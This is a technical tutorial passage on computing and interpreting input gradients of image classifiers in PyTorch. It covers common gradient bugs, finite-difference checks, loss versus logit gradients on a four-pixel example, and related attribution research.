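dL_c/dv = (dL_c/du) × (1/s)

Dividing the gradient for the normalised pixel by s therefore gives the gradient for the original pixel. For the red channel s is 0.229, so the division makes the derivative about 4.37 times larger. A derivative of 0.2 per unit of normalised red becomes 0.873 per unit on the scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255 it becomes 0.0034, because one unit on that scale is a change 255 times smaller.

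The factors for green and blue are 4.46 and 4.44. Since the three factors are within about 2% of each other, a picture of the gradient looks nearly the same whichever scale is used. The scale matters much more when someone adds a multiple of the gradient to the image or compares gradient sizes between two programs.

It is easy to get the wrong scale by reusing a variable name:

```python
image = (image - mean) / std
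logits = model(image)
```

After these lines, `image` refers to the normalised tensor, so `torch.autograd.grad(loss, image)` returns a gradient that is too small by a factor of more than 4, without any warning. With `backward()`, the same mistake leaves `image.grad` as `None`, which is easier to notice.

### When there is no gradient

A missing gradient nearly always means that the recorded path from the image to the loss is broken or that the program is reading the gradient from the wrong tensor.

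| Symptom | Usual cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `image.grad` is `None`, with no warning | the image's flag is off but the weights' flags are on | call `requires_grad_(True)` on the image before the forward pass |
| `image.grad` is `None`, with a warning about a non-leaf tensor | an operation on the image after the flag was on | set the flag after the last preparation step |
| an error with the words "does not require grad" when the backward pass starts | no-grad or inference mode, or no tensor with the flag on | run the forward pass outside that mode and check the flag |
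| an error about a tensor not used in the graph | the network received a different copy of the image | differentiate by the tensor that went into the network |

Moving an image to a graphics processor (GPU) is a common way to end up with a non-leaf tensor. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.is_leaf* gives the example of a random tensor with `requires_grad=True` followed by `.cuda()`. The GPU copy is the output of a recorded operation, so its `.grad` stays empty. The original tensor in main memory is still a leaf and receives the gradient, but the program may no longer have a variable that refers to it. With `.to(device)`, this fault can stay hidden on a laptop without a GPU, because the call has nothing to move and returns the same leaf tensor.

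No-grad mode turns off recording, which saves memory when a program only needs predictions. Programmers often wrap a prediction function in it, and anyone who reuses that function to compute gradients gets the error in the third row. Setting `requires_grad` on the image doesn't help, because no-grad mode overrides the flag. Inference mode is stricter, because a tensor created in it cannot take part in a recorded computation later. An image loaded in inference mode has to be copied with `clone()` outside that mode first. Evaluation mode has a similar name, but it does not affect recording.

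### When the gradient is wrong

Other mistakes produce a gradient of the right shape with the wrong numbers, and no error message.

One of them is to apply softmax twice. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy* takes unnormalised logits and applies the softmax itself. If the program passes it probabilities, it treats them as logits and squeezes them again. On the four-pixel classifier the damage looks like this:

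| | Loss L_2 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits passed in (correct) | 1.408 | 2.401 | -0.270 | -1.691 | -0.710 |
| Probabilities passed in | 1.218 | 0.641 | -0.028 | -0.437 | -0.204 |

The second gradient differs from the first in both size and direction, because the entry for pixel 1 shrinks to 27% of its proper size and the entry for pixel 2 to 10%. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the second softmax can never produce a confident prediction. The mistake is therefore easy to spot, because the loss falls between about 5.91 and 6.91 for any picture. Passing log-probabilities is harmless because they differ from the logits only by a constant.

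`backward()` adds to the existing values in `.grad`, so a second run on the same four-pixel image would leave 4.802 for pixel 1 instead of 2.401. If the second run used a different class, `.grad` would hold the sum of the two classes' gradients, which is harder to recognise. Setting `image.grad = None` before each run prevents this. `model.zero_grad()`, the usual command in training code, does not, because it clears only the weights' gradients, not the image's.

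By default, the loss for a batch of N pictures is the average of their individual losses. As long as the pictures do not affect each other, this divides each picture's gradient by N. Setting `reduction="sum"` in PyTorch adds the losses instead, which removes the factor of 1/N.

If the network is left in training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the pictures affect each other. Suppose a channel has a single value for each of two pictures, u_1 and u_2. Subtracting their mean from u_1 leaves (u_1 - u_2)/2, so raising u_2 by 1 lowers the first picture's value by 0.5 before the layer divides by the standard deviation. The first picture's loss then has a nonzero gradient with respect to the second picture. A batch of one is still a problem, because the layers normalise the picture by its own statistics instead of the stored ones.

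In training mode, each forward pass also updates the network's stored means and variances. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, because PyTorch stores these values separately. One can check for this mistake by running the same image alone and then in a batch with others. In evaluation mode, the image's logits should be the same both times, apart from rounding.

The program above shrinks the photograph before PyTorch starts recording, so the gradient is for the 224 by 224 crop. This is a mistake only if one wants derivatives for the original photograph. To get those, one would convert the photograph to a tensor, set the flag, and then apply `resize` and `center_crop` to the tensor. The backward pass then distributes each crop pixel's derivative over the photograph's pixels according to how much each contributed to it. If four pixels are averaged into one whose derivative is 0.8, each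 of the four gets 0.2. Pixels that contribute nothing to the crop get zero.

### ReLU at zero and other points without a slope

ReLU is not the only common function with such a point. *Autograd mechanics* gives a list of rules for them, which PyTorch applies in order:

- If the function has a derivative at the point, use it.
- If the function is convex near the point, meaning that its graph curves upwards or has an upward-opening kink, use the valid slope of smallest size.
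- If it is concave, do the same with the signs reversed.
- If it is defined at the point but none of these rules gives a value, take the limit of the slopes nearby, which may be infinite. The square root at 0 is an example.
- If the function is undefined at the point, the gradient is arbitrary and usually "not a number" (NaN).

A last rule covers random operations, which PyTorch marks as non-differentiable.

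ReLU is convex. At zero, a line with any slope from 0 to 1 touches the graph without rising above it. PyTorch uses the smallest of these slopes, 0, which is also the value used in the four-pixel example.

In the earlier case where pixel 1 has the value 1, the slope of the loss is 0.835 for brightening and 3.134 for darkening. PyTorch returns 0.835, and a central finite difference returns the average of the two slopes, 1.985. Neither number is the slope in both directions. In a trained network with ordinary photographs, a weighted sum is rarely exactly zero, so this seldom matters for ReLU.

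Ties are more likely in the max-pooling layer near the start of ResNet-50, which keeps the largest value in each small window. In a patch of uniform colour, several values in a window can tie for the largest. PyTorch then passes the whole derivative to one of them, so the gradient in such patches can show a regular pattern unrelated to the picture's content.

Undefined values cause more trouble because they spread. If a program normalises each picture by its own standard deviation instead of a fixed one, a blank picture causes a division by zero. Replacing the bad result with 0 afterwards repairs the forward pass, but the division is still in the graph, and the backward pass multiplies a derivative of zero by infinity, which gives NaN. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a collection of such faults from a neural-network library written in the proof language Lean, includes this case. Making the divisor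 nonzero before dividing, for example by adding a small constant, prevents the fault.

### A finite-difference check in double precision

PyTorch has a function called `gradcheck` that compares its gradients with finite differences. It suits small functions such as the four-pixel classifier:

```python
x = torch.tensor([0.5, 1, 0, 0.5], dtype=torch.double, requires_grad=True)
W = torch.tensor([[1, 2, 0, -1], [-1, 1, 1, 0], [0, -1, 1, 1]], dtype=torch.double)
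V = torch.tensor([[1, 0, 2], [0, 2, 1], [0.5, -2, 1]], dtype=torch.double)

def loss_2(x):
    return F.cross_entropy(V @ F.relu(W @ x), torch.tensor(1))

print(torch.autograd.grad(loss_2(x), x))       # 2.401, -0.270, -1.691, -0.710
print(torch.autograd.gradcheck(loss_2, (x,)))  # True
```

Python counts from 0, so class 2 has index 1. If pixel 1 were 1 instead of 0.5, `gradcheck` would report a failure, even though PyTorch would be following its own rule.

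For ResNet-50, checking every input this way would take 301,056 forward passes. It is more practical to check a few values by hand:

```python
import copy

model64 = copy.deepcopy(model).double()
x = image.detach().double().requires_grad_(True)

def loss_c(x):
    return F.cross_entropy(model64((x - mean) / std), torch.tensor([c]))

(exact,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss_c(x), x)

h = 1e-6
step = torch.zeros_like(x)
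step[0, 0, 112, 112] = h  # red value near the centre
with torch.no_grad():
    estimate = (loss_c(x + step) - loss_c(x - step)) / (2 * h)

print(exact[0, 0, 112, 112].item(), estimate.item())
```

The two printed numbers should agree to several digits. The check needs `double()`, which switches from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. Near a loss of 1.4, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. Dividing that gap by 2h gives 0.06, which can easily be larger than the derivative for a single pixel. With 64-bit numbers, the result is about 0.0000000001.

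A small step also makes a unit less likely to switch on or off between the two runs. ResNet-50 applies ReLU to about 9.6 million values for each picture, so a few are always close to zero. If the numbers disagree for one pixel, it is worth trying a smaller step and a few other pixels before looking for a mistake in the program.

The check confirms that PyTorch has differentiated the function in the code correctly, but not that this is the intended function. A program that mistakenly applies softmax twice would still pass, because PyTorch would correctly differentiate the loss as written.

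### One gradient per picture

A batch of pictures needs one gradient each. The `torch.func` part of PyTorch offers a way to write this that treats differentiation as an operation on functions:

```python
from torch.func import grad, vmap

def class_loss(x, c):
    logits = model((x.unsqueeze(0) - mean) / std)
    return F.cross_entropy(logits, c.unsqueeze(0))

gradients = vmap(grad(class_loss))(images, classes)
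```

`images` has the shape N × 3 × 224 × 224, and `classes` contains N class indices, which can all be different. `class_loss` handles a single image. `torch.func.grad` turns it into a function that returns the gradient, by default with respect to the first argument, here the image. `vmap` then applies that function to the whole batch at once. This code doesn't need to set `requires_grad` or clear `.grad`.

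PyTorch's *Per-sample-gradients* compares `vmap` with a loop over 64 small images. The loop took 61.68 milliseconds and `vmap` took 3.43, which is about 18 times faster. But that test computed gradients with respect to the weights, where `vmap` has a real advantage. All the images share the same weights, so an ordinary backward pass adds their gradients together instead of keeping them separate.

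Each picture has its own pixels, so this problem does not arise for input gradients. In evaluation mode, the loss for one picture does not depend on the pixels of another, and the gradient of the summed loss already contains every picture's own gradient:

```python
images.requires_grad_(True)
logits = model((images - mean) / std)
loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, classes, reduction="sum")
(gradients,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss, images)
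```

This gives the same result as the `torch.func` version, apart from rounding, with a single ordinary backward pass.

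## Loss gradient and logit gradient compared on the four-pixel classifier

The PyTorch program can return either the loss gradient or the logit gradient, depending on its last line. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw the same distinction and note that much of the work on explaining networks uses the logit. An investigator can use either gradient to push an image towards class c, but the two usually point in different directions, for reasons we can see in the small four-pixel classifier.

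### The direction of fastest increase

Let g stand for grad z_c, the gradient of the logit, and let u be a direction: a list of four numbers, one per pixel, whose squares add up to 1. If the image moves a small distance t in this direction, the logit rises by about t times the dot product

g · u = g_1 u_1 + g_2 u_2 + g_3 u_3 + g_4 u_4

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since u has length 1, the rate g · u can be at most |g|, the length of the gradient. The proof takes one line, because a squared length is never negative:

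0 ≤ |u - g/|g||² = 1 - 2(g · u)/|g| + 1

Rearranging gives g · u ≤ |g|. The two sides are equal only if the squared length is zero, which means u = g/|g|. For steps of equal length, the logit therefore rises fastest along its own gradient. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (Lu, 2025) gives the rate as |g| times the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient, so a step 60 degrees from the gradient raises the logit half as fast.

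For class 2, grad z_2 is (-2, 2, 2, 0). Its length, 3.464, is the most z_2 can rise per unit of distance in any direction.

The same proof applies to log p_c, so log p_c rises fastest along its own gradient, which is the negative of the loss gradient. Stepping against the loss gradient is therefore also steepest ascent, but on log p_c rather than the logit.

### Where the rival classes come in

Differentiating L_c = -z_c + log sum_j exp(z_j) gives

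grad L_c = sum_k p_k grad z_k - grad z_c

The sum is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. A step against the loss gradient moves the image in the direction of grad z_c minus this average.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grad z_1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | -1 |
| grad z_2 | -2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| grad z_3 | 2.5 | -1 | -2 | -0.5 |
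| Weighted average | 0.401 | 1.730 | 0.309 | -0.710 |
| Negative loss gradient for class 2 | -2.401 | 0.270 | 1.691 | 0.710 |

The last row is the second row minus the fourth, and it matches the result of the backward pass. The angle between grad z_2 and the negative loss gradient is about 34 degrees (cosine about 0.83).

Most of the difference between the two gradients is at pixel 2. Brightening it raises z_2 at a rate of 2, as fast as brightening pixel 3 does, but it raises z_1 at the same rate, so the probability of class 2 relative to class 1 doesn't change. Class 2 becomes more likely only relative to class 3, whose logit falls. The gap between z_2 and z_3 grows at a rate of 3, and class 3 has a probability of 0.090, so the entry for pixel 2 is 0.090 × 3 = 0.270.

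Pixel 4 has no effect on z_2, so its entry in the logit gradient is 0. But brightening it lowers the other two logits, which makes class 2 more probable.

Brightening a pixel raises a class's probability only if the derivative of that class's logit with respect to the pixel exceeds the probability-weighted average of the derivatives for all classes. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the same rule for proportional changes to a feature. For pixel 2, the average is 1.730, and the derivatives for classes 1 and 2 are both 2. Brightening pixel 2 therefore raises the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 and lowers that of class 3.

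A step of length 0.1 in each direction shows the difference in practice.

| Step | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | p_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Along the logit gradient | 2.058 | 1.346 | -0.318 | 0.310 |
| Against the loss gradient | 1.915 | 1.288 | -0.330 | 0.326 |

The logit step raises z_2 more but lets z_1 rise too. The loss step gives up some of the gain in z_2 to push z_1 down, and ends with the higher probability. (Pixel 2 is already white, so both steps take it slightly above 1. The arithmetic still works there, but a real picture would have to stop at white.)

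Adding the same function of the image to every logit would change all the logit gradients but not the loss gradients, because the loss gradients depend only on the differences between logits.

### The factor that shrinks with confidence

The weighted average includes class c itself. Taking its own share out of the average gives

grad L_c = -(1 - p_c) × D_c

where D_c is grad z_c minus a weighted mean of the other classes' logit gradients. Each rival k has the weight p_k/(1 - p_c), its share of the probability that class c does not have. For class 2, the weights are 0.881 for class 1 and 0.119 for class 3, and D_2 is (-3.179, 0.358, 2.238, 0.940). Multiplying by 1 - p_2 = 0.755 gives the negative loss gradient again.

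*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) re-examines a 2022 proposal by Wang and Wang to use D_c itself as an explanation, which they called "weighted contrast". Weighted contrast highlights what distinguishes a class from the most probable other classes and gives less weight to what they share.

D_c is also the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 - p_c)). Three natural measures of how strongly the classifier favours class c therefore have gradients that differ only in length.

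| Quantity | Gradient | Factor for class 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | D_c | 1 |
| log p_c | (1 - p_c) D_c | 0.755 |
| p_c | p_c (1 - p_c) D_c | 0.185 |

The last two rows differ by the factor p_c because grad log p_c equals grad p_c divided by p_c. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) also points out that the gradient of p_c alone determines the loss gradient, whereas computing it from the logits requires the gradients of all of them.

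The factor 1 - p_c approaches zero as p_c, the classifier's probability for class c, approaches one. Multiplying all the logit weights in the four-pixel classifier by a constant shows how quickly the loss gradient shrinks. The predicted class is still class 1, which is now also the chosen class.

| Constant | p_1 | Length of logit gradient | Length of loss gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.665 | 2.449 | 0.782 |
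| 5 | 0.993 | 12.25 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 48.99 | 0.00000015 |

The logit gradient grows in proportion to the constant, while the loss gradient shrinks almost to zero because log p_1 is already so close to its maximum of 0 that no change to the image can raise it much. The pixels may still matter to the decision, as in the earlier example with three clusters of points.

The factor 1 − p_c shrinks the loss gradient toward zero only when the classifier is nearly certain of the chosen class c. If the classifier is nearly certain that a photograph shows a tench, this factor is close to 1 in the loss gradient for goldfish. The gradient of the goldfish probability is still close to zero, because it is also multiplied by p_c, which is close to 0 for goldfish.

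### Rounding to zero

The exact loss gradient is rarely zero, but the computed one can be. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so in the last row of the table p_1 rounds to exactly 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_1 is then 1 - 1 = 0, so the chosen class contributes nothing to the computed gradient. Class 2 still contributes, because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near zero and its tiny probability doesn't round to zero. The program therefore returns 0.00000004 × (-2, 2, 2, 0), while the exact gradient is 0.00000004 × (-3, 0, 2, 1). Pixel 2's entry should be practically zero but is instead tied for the largest. With a constant of 200, the probability of class 2 also rounds to zero, and so does every entry of the computed gradient.

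Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For the pictures it classified correctly, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero. An attack that followed this gradient to search for misclassified pictures made little progress, so the classifier looked robust. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing the classifier's decisions, and the attack then succeeded far more often. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read ballots, also reports zero gradients in PyTorch and attributes them to low-precision arithmetic at the softmax.

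One remedy is to choose the divisor separately for each picture. An earlier method divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating the gap as a constant. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a better scaling factor from it in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. For the logits 40, 20 and 0, the earlier method divides by 20 and gets back 2, 1 and 0. The gradient is then large enough to compute accurately, but it is the gradient of a different loss. The division reduces class 2's share of the weight among class 1's rivals from practically all to 0.731, with the rest going to class 3, so the gradient changes direction as well as length. With only two classes, class 1 has a single rival, so the direction stays the same.

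For a single picture, the factor 1 - p_c affects only the length of the gradient, which is easy to correct unless rounding has destroyed the direction. In a sum over many predictions, it also determines how much each one counts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this to be a serious problem when they used weight gradients to trace a language model's answers to its training documents. The words that stated the relevant fact were often those the model predicted most confidently, so they contributed almost nothing to the sum. In one test, the method recovered 1% of the right documents with the cross-entropy loss and 35% with the log-odds. Using the log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document raised this to 100%.

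### What counts as a short step

The proof compared steps of equal Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Other measures of distance give other best directions. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) sets out the main cases.

Suppose the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel. Each pixel can then change by the full limit independently of the others, so the best step changes every pixel by that amount in the direction that increases log p_2. These directions form the sign vector (-1, 1, 1, 1). The fast gradient sign method, a well-known way to fool classifiers, takes this kind of step. The rate of increase is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, which is 5.072 here. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) proves this formula in two lines.

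If the limit applies to the total absolute change over all pixels, changing one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The best step then puts the whole change on pixel 1, which has the largest entry. The next table lists the first-order rise in log p_2 for each step under each limit.

| Step | Euclidean length 0.1 | Largest change 0.1 | Total change 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against the loss gradient | 0.303 | 0.383 | 0.181 |
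| Sign vector | 0.254 | 0.507 | 0.127 |
| Darken pixel 1 only | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Each step is the best in exactly one column.

Under some limits, several steps are equally good. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 all have entries of size 2 in grad z_2, so if the total change is limited, all of it can go to any one of them. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) shows that any division among tied pixels gives the same rate. If the largest change is limited instead, pixel 4 can increase, decrease or stay the same, because its derivative is zero.

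Rescaling the pixels has a similar effect. Suppose a program stores pixel 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. One unit on the new scale is half as much brightness, so pixel 1's entry in the gradient of log p_2 shrinks from -2.401 to -1.200. A step of -1.200 on the new scale is a step of -0.600 on the old one. In the old units, the direction is now (-0.600, 0.270, 1.691, 0.710), so pixel 3 changes the most, rather than pixel 1. Lu shows that following the gradient after such a change of coordinates is the same as using a different measure of distance in the original coordinates.

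Multiplying every pixel by the same number leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. PyTorch's normalisation for ResNet-50 scales the colour channels by nearly the same number. A step along the gradient with respect to the normalised picture gives red about 4.5% more weight relative to green than a step along the gradient with respect to the original.

### How far the direction holds

A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into linear regions. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes each region as a set of images that activate the same hidden units. Within a region, every logit is a linear function of the pixels, so the logit gradients are constant. The loss gradient still varies because it also depends on the class probabilities, which change with the pixels.

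*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a formula for the distance from an image to the edge of its region. In the four-pixel classifier, the distance at which a hidden unit switches is the absolute value of its weighted sum divided by the length of its weight vector. This distance is 0.816 for unit 1 and 0.289 for units 2 and 3. A step shorter than 0.289 in any direction therefore stays in the region, as both steps of length 0.1 did.

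Moving the image further along the negative loss gradient takes it out of the region. The weighted sum for hidden unit 3 starts at -0.5 and rises by 0.703 per unit of distance, so the unit switches on after a distance of about 0.71, and both gradients change abruptly there.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative loss gradient at the start | -2.401 | 0.270 | 1.691 | 0.710 |
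| Just before unit 3 switches on | -0.498 | 0.011 | 0.336 | 0.162 |
| Just after | -0.498 | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.002 |
| Logit gradient before | -2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit gradient after | -2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

By this point p_2 has reached 0.836, so most of the shrinkage between the first two rows comes from the factor 1 - p_2. The jump comes from unit 3, which feeds the rival logit z_1 with a weight of 2. Brightening pixel 4 had been a good way to help class 2, and now it does almost nothing. (If the pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, the unit switches on at about 0.63, at the moment when pixel 1 becomes black.)

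The starting gradient also badly overestimates the gain in log p_2 over the distance of 0.71, giving 2.16 when the actual gain is 1.23. A gain of 2.16 is impossible because log p_2 starts at -1.41 and cannot exceed 0. To move an image this far, an investigator has to recompute the gradient after each short step.

Along the logit gradient, by contrast, no hidden unit switches. The sums for units 1 and 2 rise and the sum for unit 3 stays at -0.5, so z_2 increases without limit at 3.464 per unit of distance. This is particular to the chosen weights. In ResNet-50, some units are always close to switching. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) describes the derivatives of deep networks as "not stable in general". A stable gradient in this sense is one that stays nearly constant around an image, regardless of its size. The paper offers a method for finding areas around an image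 in which the derivatives provably stay the same.

### All the loss gradients together

So far the investigator has had to choose a class. The loss gradients of all the classes can also be combined into a single description of how sensitive the prediction is. The starting point is the earlier result that the loss gradients cancel when weighted by the class probabilities:

sum_k p_k grad L_k = 0

The average of the loss gradients over the three classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, is zero. Each grad L_k is the weighted average of the logit gradients minus grad z_k, so averaging over k with the same weights subtracts that average from itself. For pixel 1, the three loss-gradient entries are -0.599, 2.401 and -2.099, and 0.665 × (-0.599) + 0.245 × 2.401 + 0.090 × (-2.099) is zero apart from rounding.

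For a small change d to the image, log p_k changes by about -grad L_k · d. The identity means that these changes always average out to zero when weighted by the probabilities. Their average square does not, and it measures how much the prediction as a whole shifts:

sum_k p_k (grad L_k · d)²

The coefficients of this expression form the input Fisher information matrix, F, which has one row and one column per pixel value. The entry for pixels i and j is the weighted average, over the classes, of the product of the loss derivatives with respect to those two pixels. Half of the expression approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

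The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions whose effects on the expression add up, and the eigenvalues give the strength of each effect. For the four-pixel image, the eigenvalues are 3.584, 0.626, 0 and 0. The most sensitive direction is (-0.745, 0.274, 0.588, 0.157), which is close to the direction of the negative loss gradient for class 2. For a step of 0.1 in this direction, the expression gives a divergence of 0.0179, and the true value is 0.0182. The zero eigenvalues correspond to directions in which small changes do not affect the classifier's output. For example, brightening pixels 1, 3 and 4 by equal amounts leaves all three logits unchanged until each pixel has gained 0.25 and hidden unit 3 switches on.

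With C classes, F has at most C - 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the identity makes one of the C loss gradients redundant. This also makes the calculation feasible for ResNet-50, where F would have more than 22 billion entries, because a C × C matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Most of the computation is then one backward pass per class.

In June 2026, Sengupta and Anastasio applied this to three tasks in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*: distinguishing two retinal conditions from healthy retinas, detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and finding an artificial bright spot in simulated brain scans. They split each image into a part that lies along the most sensitive directions and a remainder. Then they replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with noise, either those with the largest values in the sensitive part or those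 with the smallest values in the remainder. They measured the harm with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For both networks and all three tasks, the contrast in harm between the two choices of pixels was greater than for any of six established explanation methods, including Grad-CAM. In a simple network for the brain scans, the sensitive part was concentrated around the bright spot.

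The comparison has two weaknesses. First, both sets of pixels came from a single map for the six other methods, but the Fisher method's harmless pixels came from the remainder. Second, noise in those harmless pixels may do little harm for reasons unrelated to Fisher information. In a two-class task, the remainder is the image minus its component along one direction, so it is usually almost the whole image, and its smallest values mostly mark pixels that were already near zero.

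The method's other weakness is that, with two classes, it ranks the pixels exactly as the size of either class's loss gradient would. F then has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along grad z_1 - grad z_2. The sensitive part of the image is this difference multiplied by a single number. The X-ray and brain-scan tasks both have two classes, so their results are in effect results for the loss gradient, which was not among the six methods compared.

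Sengupta and Anastasio also altered each image with the fast gradient sign method and recomputed the maps. In the retinal and X-ray tasks, the correlation between the sensitive part before and after the alteration was close to zero. They take this as a sign that the map is sensitive to the alteration and warn against treating it as proof that the map is faithful to the network. The result also shows how local the map is, since a small change to the image replaced it almost entirely.

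## Which output to differentiate: evidence from trained networks

Logit gradients are still the more common choice for explaining classifiers, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). The choice matters in large networks as well as in the four-pixel classifier. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens in a language model's prompt by their influence on the next token's logit and on its log-probability. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.57 (1 would mean the same order).

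The rankings for the log-probability and the probability correlated even less, at 0.47. This is odd because the two gradients differ only by a common factor, so rankings based on a single gradient would be identical. Either the method combined several gradients, or rounding changed the order.

### One classifier, many logit gradients

The main argument against differentiating the logit is that a classifier's predictions do not determine it. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that one can add any function of the pixels, g(x), to every logit without changing the probabilities, losses or loss gradients. Each logit gradient, however, becomes grad z_k + grad g.

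For the four-pixel classifier, take g = 5x_4.

| | Original | With 5x_4 added to every logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| grad z_2 | (-2, 2, 2, 0) | (-2, 2, 2, 5) |
| grad L_2 | (2.401, -0.270, -1.691, -0.710) | (2.401, -0.270, -1.691, -0.710) |

Pixel 4 had no effect on z_2, but it now has the largest entry in the gradient, even though the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. If the image had a fifth pixel that the classifier ignored, adding 5x_5 to every logit would make that pixel look the most important for class 2 without changing the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

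Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a full-size convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations at the top left position of its last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at an inner layer to weight the layer's channels, then adds the weighted channels into one coarse map.

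In a photograph with a soccer ball, the altered network's logit heatmap moved to the upper left corner, while the probability heatmap stayed in place. The same corner was highlighted for the class "maze" in this photograph, although the other maps for that class followed the lines drawn on the grass. A photograph of a dog gave the same result. These are only a few pictures, but the algebra guarantees that the probability heatmaps will not change for any picture.

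Someone could upload such a network to a public repository, and users would have trouble noticing the alteration because its predictions are unchanged. Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the training pictures. A heatmap that marks the watermark is an accurate picture of a bad classifier, whereas the corner in the altered VGG19 has no special role in the classifier's decisions.

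Further training would not remove the added term, since the loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas think a similar shift could conceivably arise by accident. A large shift seems unlikely with ordinary training, however, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights from a given hidden unit to all the logits by amounts that also add up to zero. The average of those weights stays at its starting value, or shrinks if the training penalises large weights. Training usually starts from small random weights centred on zero, so with 1,000 classes the average is close to zero, and the average of all the logit gradients should be too. The shift argument proves that predictions alone do not determine the logit gradient, but not that the logit gradient of a normally trained network is arbitrary.

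### Subtracting the shared part

Subtracting one logit from another cancels any term that all the logits share. In the four-pixel classifier, the average of the three logit gradients is (0.5, 1, 0, -0.5). Subtracting it from grad z_2 gives (-2.5, 1, 2, 0.5), and adding 5x_4 to every logit does not change this result.

Several recent heatmap methods use this. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies it to Grad-CAM. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose heatmap values add up exactly to the logit if the last layer has no added constants. They prove that adding the same pattern to every class's HiResCAM map never changes the prediction, whatever the pattern is. They therefore subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels the added pattern. Together, these differences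 determine the class probabilities. Setpal and Liu use them in training to penalise a network for relying on the background of a picture.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, keep the trained network but add a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and they draw the heatmaps from that layer. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 that classifies birds, masking the picture with the new heatmap lowered the network's confidence by 19.1% on average, compared with 46.4% for the original heatmap. Results for locating objects in ImageNet photographs were mixed: the success rate rose from 37.0% to 44.7% with VGG-16 and fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with ResNet-50. The new layer has its own weights and does not produce the network's prediction, so its heatmaps explain a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

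### Logits as a description of the images

Even if ordinary training keeps logit gradients from being arbitrary, that may not explain why they often highlight the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they do so because the logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like.

Suppose that all classes are equally common, and that the probability density of an image x within class k is proportional to exp(z_k(x)), with the same constant for every class. (A density measures how likely images near x are.) Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class k for a given image, and the formula is exactly the softmax. We can therefore read each logit as an unnormalised log-density:

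log p(x | k) = z_k(x) - constant

The constant does not depend on the image, so the gradient of the log-density is grad z_k. On this reading, a step along the logit gradient makes the image more typical of the class. In the four-pixel classifier, brightening pixel 3 by 0.1 raises z_2 by 0.2, which multiplies the image's density within class 2 by exp(0.2), about 1.22.

Under this reading, adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the density within every class by exp(g(x)), up to a constant factor. This changes which images count as typical, but not how the classifier divides probability between the classes for a given image. Training with cross-entropy only rewards getting those class probabilities right.

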